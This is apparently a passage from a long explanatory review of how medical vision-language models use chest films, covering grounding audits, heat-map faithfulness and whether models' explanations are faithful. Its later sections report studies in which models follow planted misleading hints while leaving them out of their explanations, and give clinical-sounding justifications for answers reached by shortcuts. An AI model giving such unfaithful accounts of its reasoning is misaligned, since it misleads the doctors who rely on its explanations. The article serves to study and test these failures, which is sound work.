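MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B are text-only baselines, so they never received the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, received the films but answered yes to nearly every question regardless of what they showed. RAD-DINO is a baseline with no language model, only an image encoder and a simple classifier for each finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B has the highest grounding rate, but covering a corner of the image disrupted its answers slightly more often than covering the finding did, and its figures are based on only 25 answers.

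Accuracy does not distinguish these groups. Gemma-4-26B, the best system, beat the text-only MedGemma by only 5.7 points on the questions that both answered. MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 3.7 points below its text-only relative.

The mix of questions helped the text-only models. The right answer is yes for all 452 questions with a box and no for 603 of the 723 questions about report sentences. Of those report sentences, 120 contain errors such as typos, which a reader can spot without the film. On CheXpert, a second collection of films, MedGemma-1.5-4B beat the text-only model by 5.5 points. Lotfinia and colleagues take this to mean that guessing from text carries over to new data less well than reading images does.

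The swap test replaces the film with another that has the same label, so a perfect reader would give the same answer every time and score 100. A model with no image would also score 100, so that score is inconclusive unless the other measures agree. Gemma-4-26B kept four in five of its correct answers after the swap, which shows that the film has some influence on its answers but doesn't show that the influence is small. The team suggests also swapping in a film with the opposite label, which would distinguish a perfect reader from a model with no image because the perfect reader's answer would then change every time.

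Image use also varied by finding. Covering pneumonia in the image changed 63.2% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, and covering an enlarged heart changed half of GPT-5's. For most systems that used the image, covering lung opacity, a vague term for any whitish area, changed no answers. A hospital would therefore have to ask about image use for each finding it cares about.

All five image-using systems had lower grounding rates on anteroposterior films, the view that portable machines usually produce, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of them. The rate for Gemma-4-26B was 25.1%, compared with 73.0% on standard films of standing patients, and the rate for GPT-5 was 22.0%, compared with 38.9%. If the models rely more on guesswork for portable films, they do so for the sickest patients. The lower rates may also have a more benign explanation, because very ill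 patients often have disease in several places, and covering one leaves the others visible.

Lotfinia and colleagues also looked at whether doctors could use a model's stated probabilities to spot answers given without using the image. Gemma-4-26B's average confidence was 97.5% for correct answers that changed when the rectangle covered the finding, and 45.6% for its other correct answers. The team concludes that confidence is partly informative in models that use the image, but is not a sufficient safeguard in any of them.

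Even the limited conclusion seems weakly supported. The formula in the paper gives the probability of "yes", and "yes" is the right answer to every question with a box. So the answers that passed the covering test are all "yes", while the remaining correct answers are a mixture of "yes" and "no". That difference alone would create a gap between the two groups. Also, 1,333 of the remaining answers were for films without a box, so nobody had tested whether they were grounded.

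### How radiologists did on the same test

Two radiologists answered 80 of the questions, including versions with parts of the film covered. One was right 81.3% of the time and changed 23.1% of the correct answers when a rectangle covered the finding. So an expert often gives the same answer with the marked finding hidden, because the rest of the film still offers clues. Compared with the radiologist's 23.1%, Gemma-4-26B's 33.2% looks reasonable.

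The other radiologist was right 58.8% of the time and never changed an answer when something was covered. By the audit's measures, this board-certified radiologist, who had the film on the screen, looks the same as a model that ignores it. The two radiologists agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The text-only MedGemma scored 2.5 percentage points higher than the better of the two readers, which was not a significant difference. The uncertainty ranges from 10 points lower to 15 points higher, so 80 questions are too few to show that the two are equally accurate. The sample also seems to have favored the model, which scored about 84% on it but 60% on the full set. The sample had to include questions with a box for the covering test. The correct answer to these questions is always yes, and the model had answered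 415 of the 452 in the full set correctly.

The boxes are another weak point, because only 48.3% of the 120 that a radiologist checked fully contained the evidence for the finding. The figure was 100% for an enlarged heart, which has an obvious outline, and 6.7% for pulmonary edema, which is fluid spread through the lungs. If a finding extends beyond the box, a model that reads the film properly can keep its answer, and the audit will count that answer as ungrounded. Among the boxes that fully covered the finding, Gemma-4-26B's grounding rate was 43.9%, though this is based on 41 answers.

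A film with a black rectangle on it is also unlike the films the models were trained on, so some answers may change because the picture is strange. The corner rectangle only partly corrects for this, and a realistic edit that removes just the finding would be a better test. Finally, the team shrank all films for the language models to 224 by 224 pixels, far coarser than the 1,024-pixel images that the Illinois reporting model receives. The grouping of the systems did not change at 512 pixels, in a smaller sample. For all these reasons, the grounding rate should be read as a lower limit on image use. A rate of zero is still a warning when the model's answers also don't change after any other change to the film.

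### When the text outweighs the image

Radiologists also read the clinical history, so using text is not in itself a flaw in a model. The danger is that a model will base its answer on the text even when the image shows that answer is wrong.

*A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* gave three chatbots 138 visual cases from internal medicine, first with the image alone and then with a brief history added. With the history, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 80.4%, Gemini's from 39.9% to 72.5% and DeepSeek's from 30.4% to 75.4%. The gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT shrank from 20 points to 5, so much of the final accuracy evidently came from the history. It is unclear how much the image still contributed, because the chatbots were not tested with the history alone.

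*Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* tested four models under all three conditions (text alone, image alone, and both together) on 200 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All four did best with both, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high reached 94% accuracy. Both inputs therefore helped overall, though either could still have misled a model in particular cases.

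In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, clinical context raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% over 1,260 answers, but it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The answers often listed symptoms or the patient's age and sex as reasons for the diagnosis, even when that information was vague. In 70.2% of the answers, the description of the image fitted the model's diagnosis, whether or not the findings described were present. A doctor who checks whether the description and diagnosis agree would therefore accept many answers in which both are wrong.

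*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models on cases of low back pain in which the text alone could lead them to the main diagnosis. One patient had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and the laboratory results included HLA-B27, an inherited marker that points to it. The models named the disease, but across cases of this type they repeatedly missed second conditions that could be found only in the images. A doctor who saw only the correct main diagnosis would have overestimated how well the models read scans.

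A tester would learn more by making the text and image disagree on purpose. For example, they could submit a normal chest film twice, once with the note "routine check before surgery" and once with "fever and cough, pneumonia suspected". If the draft reports clear lungs the first time and pneumonia the second, the note caused the change. A doctor could run this check on a single case if the software allowed edits to the text, but a system that collects its inputs automatically, like the one in Illinois, may not allow them.

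### Catching ungrounded answers automatically

Some researchers want software to stop an ungrounded answer before a doctor sees it. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a filter that judges whether the image suits the question. It uses CLIP, the general-purpose image and text encoder, separately from the model that answers. After each layer of the encoder, the filter compares the image patches with the question and keeps the ten that match best. With a suitable image, the match should become closer from the early layers to the late ones. With an unrelated image, it should stay fairly flat. The filter combines four numbers into one score:

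score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain from early to late + 0.10 × slope

Miah and colleagues tested this on 19,004 image-question pairs, a quarter of which belonged together. The rest had an unrelated image of the same type, an image of a different type or a black picture, so a model that answered every question would wrongly answer 75% of all pairs. Without a filter, the 14 models wrongly answered 57.3 to 75.0% of all pairs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than the Claude and GPT models in the two larger studies, so the weakness does not seem to have disappeared with newer releases.

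The filter alone cut the rate to 7.5%. A larger version that adds other signals, including the model's own judgement of whether the image fits, cut it to between 5.9 and 7.2%. Unsuitable pairs make up three quarters of the total, so 8 to 10% of them still got through. The larger version also put 12 to 16% of all pairs in the wrong category, and some of those errors would be refusals to answer a legitimate question.

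Such a filter would help catch failed uploads and mixed-up file types. It would probably not flag another patient's chest film, because a question like "is there fluid around the lung?" suits any chest film. It also cannot show whether the model uses a suitable image when given one.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside the model for signs that an answer might not depend on the image. They compared answers given with and without the image, and labelled an answer suspect if both versions reached the same conclusion in similar words. They then trained simple classifiers to detect suspect answers from the model's internal numbers while the image was present. On radiology questions, a classifier that examined one answer at a time was right 72 to 75% of the time in two open models, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose to 96 to 97% when the classifier could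 compare two matched answers, but a doctor at work has only one answer.

The label only approximates whether a model uses the image, because a model may give the same answer with and without the image when the image confirms what the text suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that the label covers two different faults. A model may answer from the text without using visual information, or it may form an internal representation of an image that is not there. Under this hypothesis, rewriting the training questions so that they give less away might correct the first fault but would do little about the second. The researchers' method requires the model's internal numbers, which companies do not release for closed models such as GPT-5.

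A third approach builds the removal test into the product. The software runs each case with and without the image and withholds the answer if the two outputs barely differ. Asadi and colleagues report that one such system for heart images, described in a companion study, never answered when the image was missing and lost no diagnostic accuracy.

Work on correcting this fault through training is less advanced. Asadi and colleagues suspect that training causes the fault because it rewards right answers however the model reaches them, and the text is often the easiest way to reach them. Lotfinia and colleagues likewise conclude that better grounding will need training that explicitly rewards use of the image. Their audit can only measure whether such training has worked.

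### Records, signals and genomic data

Many clinical models, like the glaucoma detector mentioned earlier, take more than an image and a question as input. A common way to measure how much each input contributes is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players.

Take an invented model that predicts from a chest X-ray and a clinical note whether a patient will need intensive care. Its accuracy is 0.50 with neither input, 0.58 with the image alone, 0.70 with the text alone and 0.74 with both. The contribution of the image depends on when it arrives. If it comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.58, a gain of 0.08. If the text is already there, the image raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74, a gain of only 0.04. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

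image: (0.08 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.06

text: (0.20 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.18

The two shares add up to 0.24, the whole improvement from 0.50 to 0.74. This is the method's main appeal. But the image adds less when the model already has the text, because the two partly carry the same information. The method splits the credit for that overlap equally, which is a convention and doesn't follow from anything about the patients or the model.

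The convention can hide important differences. Here are two more invented models:

| Inputs available | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image only | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Text only | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Shapley value of the image | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Shapley value of the text | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Model A needs both inputs, perhaps because it has to compare the X-ray with the date of an operation in the note, while model B works with either one alone. If the X-ray fails to upload, model A does no better than chance and model B is as accurate as before, yet the two models have identical Shapley values. A hospital should therefore ask a developer for the accuracy with each combination of inputs, not just the Shapley values.

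A share also doesn't show which information in the input the model used. The text's 0.18 may come from the patient's symptoms or from the word "ICU". A tester can divide the note into smaller parts and repeat the calculation, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Two inputs have four combinations and 20 laboratory values have more than a million, so for larger sets the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

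With records and signals, it is also hard to define what removing an input means. If a tester deletes a blood test, the model may still gain information from the gap by treating it as a sign that no doctor thought the test necessary. Replacing a heart tracing with zeros produces a flat line, which looks like a stopped heart. Testers can avoid these problems by using a value from another patient, but this can create patients who could not exist, such as a man with a positive pregnancy test. Similarly, when genes normally switch on together, replacing the value for one without the others produces a pattern that no tumour would show. The model's response to such records may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

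## Do heat maps show what the model relied on?

Covering a film patch by patch takes hundreds of runs of the model. A heat map, also called a saliency map, looks like a quicker way to learn the same thing. It is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that some method rates as important, and the three common methods measure different things. If the bright area lies over the base of the left lung and the draft report mentions fluid there, most readers will assume that the model found the fluid by examining that spot. Whether they are right depends on how the software calculated the colours.

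### How the maps are made

**Grad-CAM.** The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, the older image classifiers that Zech and colleagues tested. A late layer of such a network holds hundreds of small grids, or feature maps, each with high values wherever the network has detected a certain pattern. For a film of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical grid has 7 by 7 cells. To make a map for "pleural effusion", the software takes these steps:

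1. It runs the film through the network and stores the feature maps.
2. For every cell, it calculates how fast the effusion score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly. This rate is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients within each feature map, which gives one weight per feature map.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.
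5. It stretches the grid over the film and colours it.

Suppose a network had only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Their values are 3 and 1 at the lung base, so the heat there is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. Their values are 0 and 4 in a corner of the film, which gives −0.8, and the software replaces this with zero. The doctor sees a bright lung base and a blank corner, even though something there counted against an effusion.

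Grad-CAM shows only roughly where patterns that raise the score occur. Each cell in the map covers a square 32 pixels wide and draws on a larger area around it, so the map can't outline a small nodule. The gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change in the network's internal values, which may be quite different from the effect of removing the finding altogether.

**Attention maps.** Vision-language models contain many attention heads, small units that pass information between tokens. A head gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions:

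output of the head = Σⱼ Mⱼ Vⱼ

Mⱼ is the weight on token *j*, and Vⱼ is the token's value, the content that the head takes from it. An attention map shows only the weights. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) made its maps by taking the weights from the last text token to MedGemma's 256 image tokens, averaging them over all heads in layers 10 to 20, and arranging them in a 16-by-16 grid.

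A token with a large attention weight but almost no content may contribute much less than a token with a small weight and a lot of content. The encoder also mixes information from the rest of the film into each patch's token. If the software rescales the colours for each film, some patch will be bright even when the image has no effect on the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues object that both kinds of map show where a model attends but don't establish that its output depends on the image.

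**Occlusion maps.** Here the software covers one patch at a time and records how far the model's preference for its answer drops:

effect of a patch = margin on the original film − margin with the patch covered

Making an occlusion map with 256 patches takes 256 extra runs per film. Of the three methods, only occlusion measures what happens to the answer when part of the image is missing. Anyone who can submit edited images and get back a score for the answer can use it, whereas Grad-CAM and attention maps require the model's internal numbers. But if fluid is visible in two patches and either is enough for the diagnosis, covering them one at a time changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

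### Early warnings

The best-known warning came from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that there was nothing real to learn. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same map for a scrambled network as for a trained one. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without training. On a chest X-ray, such a map would clearly outline the ribs and heart, and could look very convincing.

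Plain Grad-CAM passed, so its heat maps could show what the model relied on. Passing doesn't prove that they do, because a map can change with the network and still mark the wrong places.

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays. The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the disease, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Some clinical practices were already using such maps for quality assurance. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's decisions about individual patients.

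Heat maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counted how often the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline that experts had drawn around a finding. On 520 findings, the rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer design built on attention. Radiologists who marked the most representative point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. On a larger set of findings from a Vietnamese collection, the two networks' rates were 32.7% and 22.4%. *XBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in seven image-text models like those described at the start. Their maps matched radiologists' markings better for large findings than for small or diffuse ones.

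When a heat map misses the area radiologists outlined, the model may have used the wrong region, or it may have used the right one and the map failed to show it. Comparing maps with outlines can't distinguish these cases, so someone also has to find out which regions the model's answer depends on.

### Attention compared with cause

Sadanandan and Behzadan made that comparison. They tested the standard MedGemma, two versions of it fine-tuned to give more consistent answers when a question is reworded, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, and two chest X-ray models, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent. They used two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers as controls.

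The first test used 637 cases from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. In the standard MedGemma, attention covered the true boxes less (a score of 0.037) than boxes shifted to one side (0.042) or placed at random far away (0.052). The second test used 643 cases from CheXlocalize, which has precise outlines of ten kinds of finding. No method of drawing a heat map for a vision-language model put more than 22% of its total heat inside the outlines.

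The causal test used occlusion maps to check whether the patches with the most attention were also those that weakened the answer most when covered. The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if attention and occlusion rank the patches in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Share of attention inside the boxes | Share of occlusion effect inside the boxes |
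|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, standard | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, a few layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

In MedGemma, the boxes contain a larger share of the occlusion effect than of the attention, so a doctor who judged the model by its attention map would underestimate how much it used the finding. In Qwen3-VL, a fifth of the attention lies on the finding, but covering the finding has little effect, so the doctor would make the more dangerous error of overestimating how much the model used it.

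LLaVA-RAD is the only model whose attention map correlates positively with the effect of covering each patch, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. If covering one patch shifts the model's preference by 0.0002 and covering another shifts it by 0.0001, the first ranks higher, even though neither shift could change an answer. LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation therefore means only that its attention map slightly matches the order of effects that are close to zero.

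More elaborate maps did no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested three in the MedGemma models: attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers; attention weighted by gradients; and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. When they counted any shift in the answer, up or down, all three had correlations of −0.18 to −0.28.

These correlations are weak and not always negative. On 300 questions from the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR, raw attention in the MedGemma models correlated slightly positively with the occlusion effect, at 0.05 to 0.06. The results suggest that attention provides almost no information about which patches matter, not that a model relies on whatever its map leaves dark. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard because it misses evidence that appears in several patches, though changing the fill used to cover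 the patches never produced a positive correlation.

Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary classifiers to show that the tests can be passed. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps beat shuffled maps on every measure of location, and the researchers infer that the fault lies in the vision-language models' maps rather than the tests. The contrast between the two kinds of model is less sharp than that suggests. One classifier put only 20.9% of its heat inside the outlines, slightly less than the best MedGemma map, with 21.4%. Its hottest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for raw attention in the MedGemma version with all layers fine-tuned. Another test revealed the image piece by piece, in the order set by the map. A classifier scored 0.690 with its own map and 0.666 with a random order, and the paper treats differences up to that size (0.024) as small in the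 vision-language models. The paper also doesn't report a correlation between the classifiers' maps and occlusion, so its most important finding, that the vision-language models' maps don't track cause, has no positive control.

CheXagent doesn't expose its attention to the image, so the researchers covered the boxes radiologists had drawn and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had a much larger effect, but on PadChest there was no clear difference. The test showed, without a heat map, that a model can use the right region on one hospital's films and not on another's.

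### Similar maps, different answers

Attention is a poor guide partly because the map leaves out the values, the content that a head takes from each patch. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, tested how much this omission matters with pairs of scans of the same patient, one plain and one taken with a contrast agent, which makes tumours easier to see. The anatomy was aligned, so any difference in the model's answer had to come from what the contrast agent revealed.

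The models often attended to similar places in both scans but gave different answers. One model, asked how many tumours a liver contained, answered "solitary" from the plain scan and, correctly, "multiple" from the contrast scan. Its two attention maps looked very similar, so a doctor who used the map to check the wrong answer would have seen nothing wrong.

Zhao and colleagues then took liver questions that a model got wrong on the plain scan but right on the contrast scan. They swapped either the attention weights or the values between the two scans.

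| Model | Part swapped | Change in accuracy on the plain scan (points) | Change in accuracy on the contrast scan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Attention weights | +22.4 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Values | +37.6 | −24.9 |
| MedGemma | Attention weights | +34.8 | −12.3 |
| MedGemma | Values | +57.8 | −32.1 |

Swapping the values had the larger effect in both models and both directions. Even when the researchers added 50% noise to the attention weights, the contrast scan's values raised accuracy on the plain scan by 32 points in Qwen3-VL and 49 in MedGemma.

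The choice of questions inflates all of these numbers. The model started with every answer wrong on the plain scan and right on the contrast scan, so any disturbance could only improve its results on the plain scan and worsen them on the contrast scan. The comparison between rows is fairer, but swapping the values at every layer transfers most of what the model has extracted from the other scan, so a large effect is to be expected. Attention clearly matters too, since swapping the weights alone corrected between a fifth and a third of the wrong answers. The experiment does show that two nearly identical maps can accompany a right and a wrong answer.

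Some models may not need separate information about each part of an image. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout used their own version of LLaVA-Rad, which normally receives 1,369 image tokens per film. When they averaged these into a single token, the quality of the reports stayed the same. The average still carries information about the film, because the encoder has processed all of it. But the language model has no separate patches to attend to, so the usual kind of attention map could not distinguish one part of the film from another.

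### Maps of average anatomy

Many findings usually appear in the same place, so a heat map can highlight the right area without reflecting anything about the particular patient. An enlarged heart, for example, is always in the lower middle of the chest. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the convolutional network's hottest point fell inside the marked area for 96.4% of enlarged hearts on NIH films. A dot in the same position on every film might have done nearly as well.

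Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared models' heat maps with templates, built from averaged data, that showed where each disease usually appears. They tested MAIRA-2, a report-writing model from Microsoft, along with MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and LLaVA, a general-purpose model. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, a Russian news report on the audit, describes the comparison. On typical cases, the models' maps located the disease no better than the templates. But when the finding differed markedly from the average, the maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma followed the individual image.

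According to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, the heat maps located disease less well when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, the map results from the diagnosis and can't serve as evidence for it.

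Doctors therefore learn least from a heat map when the bright patch is in the usual location. A template would also put a bright patch over the heart next to the words "enlarged heart". A bright patch on an unusual lesion in an unusual place is better evidence that the model responded to the particular film, although the audit does not show that the answer depended on that patch.

### Is overlap the wrong yardstick?

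Two radiologists also rated the Hyderabad audit's maps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped most with the regions radiologists marked, but the two raters preferred MedGemma's. The researchers think a broader map may be more useful because a radiologist needs to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent.

Overlap is also arguably the wrong thing to measure. A radiologist outlines the disease, but the evidence for it may lie elsewhere. Fluid in the lungs often comes with an enlarged heart, for example, and a competent radiologist uses both. A map that marked the heart would score badly for overlap but could still be faithful. If a model relied on a chest drain, a faithful map would mark the drain and score badly for overlap, even though it had exposed a fault in the model.

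The argument fits the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explainability features in medical imaging, uses overlap to measure plausibility. If overlap is the wrong test, developers need to supply a better one. The natural candidate is to cover the highlighted region and see whether the model's answer changes.

Some developers now make heat maps that change with the question. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapted version of Grad-CAM for a report-drafting model from the company Harrison.ai. It can highlight different parts of the same film when the user asks about different findings. This improves on a single map per film, because a map that stayed the same for "is there a fracture?" and "is there fluid?" would be useless for checking either answer. However, the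 claim comes from the developer, and the model is not cleared for clinical use. A map can also change with the question because the name of the disease indicates where to look, as Faizan suggests.

A radiologist's approval is no more reliable a test than overlap. In *Cross-modal triage network*, Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) built a model that ranks chest X-rays by urgency from the image and the referring doctor's note. They chose attention maps over Grad-CAM because they thought Grad-CAM poorly reflected how the model decides. A radiologist graded 116 of the attention maps and found that 54.3% marked a clinically acceptable location.

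Yet adding the film barely improved the model's performance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the reference labels, the full model scored 0.909, a version trained on the notes alone scored 0.908, and a version trained on images alone scored 0.395. The full model may still have used the film for information that the note also contained, but the acceptable maps are no evidence that it did. Its urgency rankings also agreed poorly with the radiologist's (0.14 on the same scale, over 100 cases), even though its maps were acceptable.

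### Attention to text printed on the film

A heat map can be useful without being a complete explanation, because it can raise a suspicion that someone then tests. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 attention heads of a vision transformer separately, on 200 chest films of the kind used in COVID-19 research. On a film with "D CLINO" printed in the top left corner, one head put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of that text. An even spread would have put 0.5% there, and no other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch.

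On 123 of the 200 films, this head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the chest. The researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture copied from its surroundings. On the affected films, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half on average, while on the other films it hardly changed. The printed text had evidently drawn its attention. The same head behaved this way on 79% of a sample of NIH films, and two related networks had similar heads.

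An ordinary attention map would probably have hidden this, because it averages many heads and the others were far less concentrated. Examining heads one by one is therefore a real advance for finding shortcuts, but it requires access to the model's internal values.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi's evidence doesn't establish their further claim that the head is part of a shortcut that ordinary testing can't detect. They found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, so the network had no chance to learn that printed text predicts disease. The head seems to respond to strong local contrast, which text on a film has plenty of. The behavior persisted on 121 of the 123 affected films after the network was fine-tuned on 200 chest films, but harmless behavior would persist too if nothing in training penalized it.

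The more direct test found no sign that the classifier depended on these heads to exploit the text. In a classifier already fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays, removing the head changed the prediction for 4.9% of the affected films and 5.2% of the others. Removing three suspicious heads at once changed 9.8% and 11.7%. If the classifier had depended on them to exploit the text, predictions for the affected films should have changed more often. Muhumuza and Kalenzi believe that other parts of the network carry the same information and compensate for the removed heads. That is possible, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that registers the text but doesn't use it for the diagnosis. The paper reports how painting over the text changed the head's attention, but not whether it changed any diagnosis. Running the classifier on the same films with and without the text would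 come closer to settling this, and a hospital could do it with an image editor and no access to the attention heads.

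## Can a doctor question the model and trust its explanation?

A vision-language model answers in words, so a doctor can ask it why it flagged possible pneumonia. The explanation will usually be fluent and medically sensible, but whether it reflects how the model reached that finding depends partly on how the model generated the explanation.

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from everything that precedes it, including the image, the note, the question and its own output so far. Some models write a reasoning trace, a series of steps, before the answer. The trace can influence the answer but isn't guaranteed to. If a doctor then asks "why did you say that?", the model generates new text to fit the conversation. This text can't have influenced the original answer, and it may or may not match how the network produced that answer.

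Some systems attach a marked image region to each sentence of a report. The doctor can see where to look, but not whether the sentence depended on that region. Other systems state a confidence, such as 85%, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right without giving reasons for it.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can still imitate a justification made up after the answer was known. *CORTEX* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about chest CT scans, contains reasoning traces that a language model wrote after receiving the correct answer and the radiologist's report. Under the grading instructions in *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), a trace about a chest X-ray can pass if it is medically sound, supports the official answer and doesn't mention knowing that answer. Such traces may be medically sound, but a model that imitates them learns what a convincing argument for the right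 answer looks like.

### Planting a misleading hint

To test an explanation, researchers can add a misleading hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation has to mention it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried this on 100 text-only questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line saying that one of the wrong options was correct. ChatGPT-5 then chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Without the hint, the models answered 86 to 92% of the questions correctly.

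ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did. The hint was crude, and a model trained to follow instructions may well treat such a line as an instruction. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to justify, because a doctor who read only the explanation would have seen a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign that the hint had led to it.

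In a hospital, a hint might be a colleague's opinion in the notes or an arrow on the film. Moll and colleagues added similar cues to questions about chest X-rays, including a fake radiologist's opinion and a box drawn on the image. According to the summary in *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026), the text cues shifted the models' explanations more than the image cues did, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

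Even an explanation that mentions the hint is no safeguard, because it can leave out another influence on the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked small open models about non-medical pictures, such as the colour of a polygon. They added marks endorsing a wrong answer to 50 pictures that one model, Qwen2.5-VL, had got right. The model chose that answer for 44 pictures, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading sentence, the model mentioned a cue more often but gave more wrong answers. It chose the wrong answer for 49 pictures, and only six of those explanations mentioned neither cue. In 35 of the 49 cases, the explanation mentioned the sentence but not the marks.

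Asking the model to list its evidence and disclose any cues didn't solve the problem. In a comparison on 40 of the pictures, the silent errors fell from six to none, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer for 39. The team chose its main comparison after the fact, and the pattern varied between models and tasks, so these figures are best read as proof that a model can disclose a cue and still follow it.

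### Deleting the stated reasons

Researchers can also start from the reasons the explanation gives. If a model cites the patient's fever as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia, deleting the fever from the case should affect the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 text-only exam questions. Each model cited about five clinical concepts per question. The researchers deleted them from the question one at a time and computed:

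score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

The score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer, so three out of five gives 0.6. On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the model reaches many correct answers through shortcuts and then justifies them in clinical language.

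A less worrying explanation is that redundant clues alone could produce lower scores for correct answers. As with covering a film patch by patch, deleting one fact at a time may change nothing if the remaining facts are enough for the diagnosis. Easy questions tend to contain several sufficient clues, and models tend to answer these questions correctly. The scores were indeed lowest on the questions that most models got right.

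The score also doesn't subtract the answer changes that would happen by chance. Models that gave less consistent answers to the same question tended to score higher, as one would expect if some answers would have changed anyway. The paper's worked example counts DiGeorge syndrome as a reason that drove the answer, but the syndrome doesn't appear in the printed case, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

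Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test by blacking out the passage that a model had quoted for each step of its reasoning. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Average accuracy still fell by one to five points because there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. ChatGPT, for example, had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones.

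Deletion can show that a model didn't need a reason it gave, but an explanation can also leave out a reason that mattered. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimated how strongly each fact in a case influenced the answer and compared this with how often the explanations mentioned it. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it, so a doctor who checked only the stated reasons would have missed it.

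### Editing the reasoning trace

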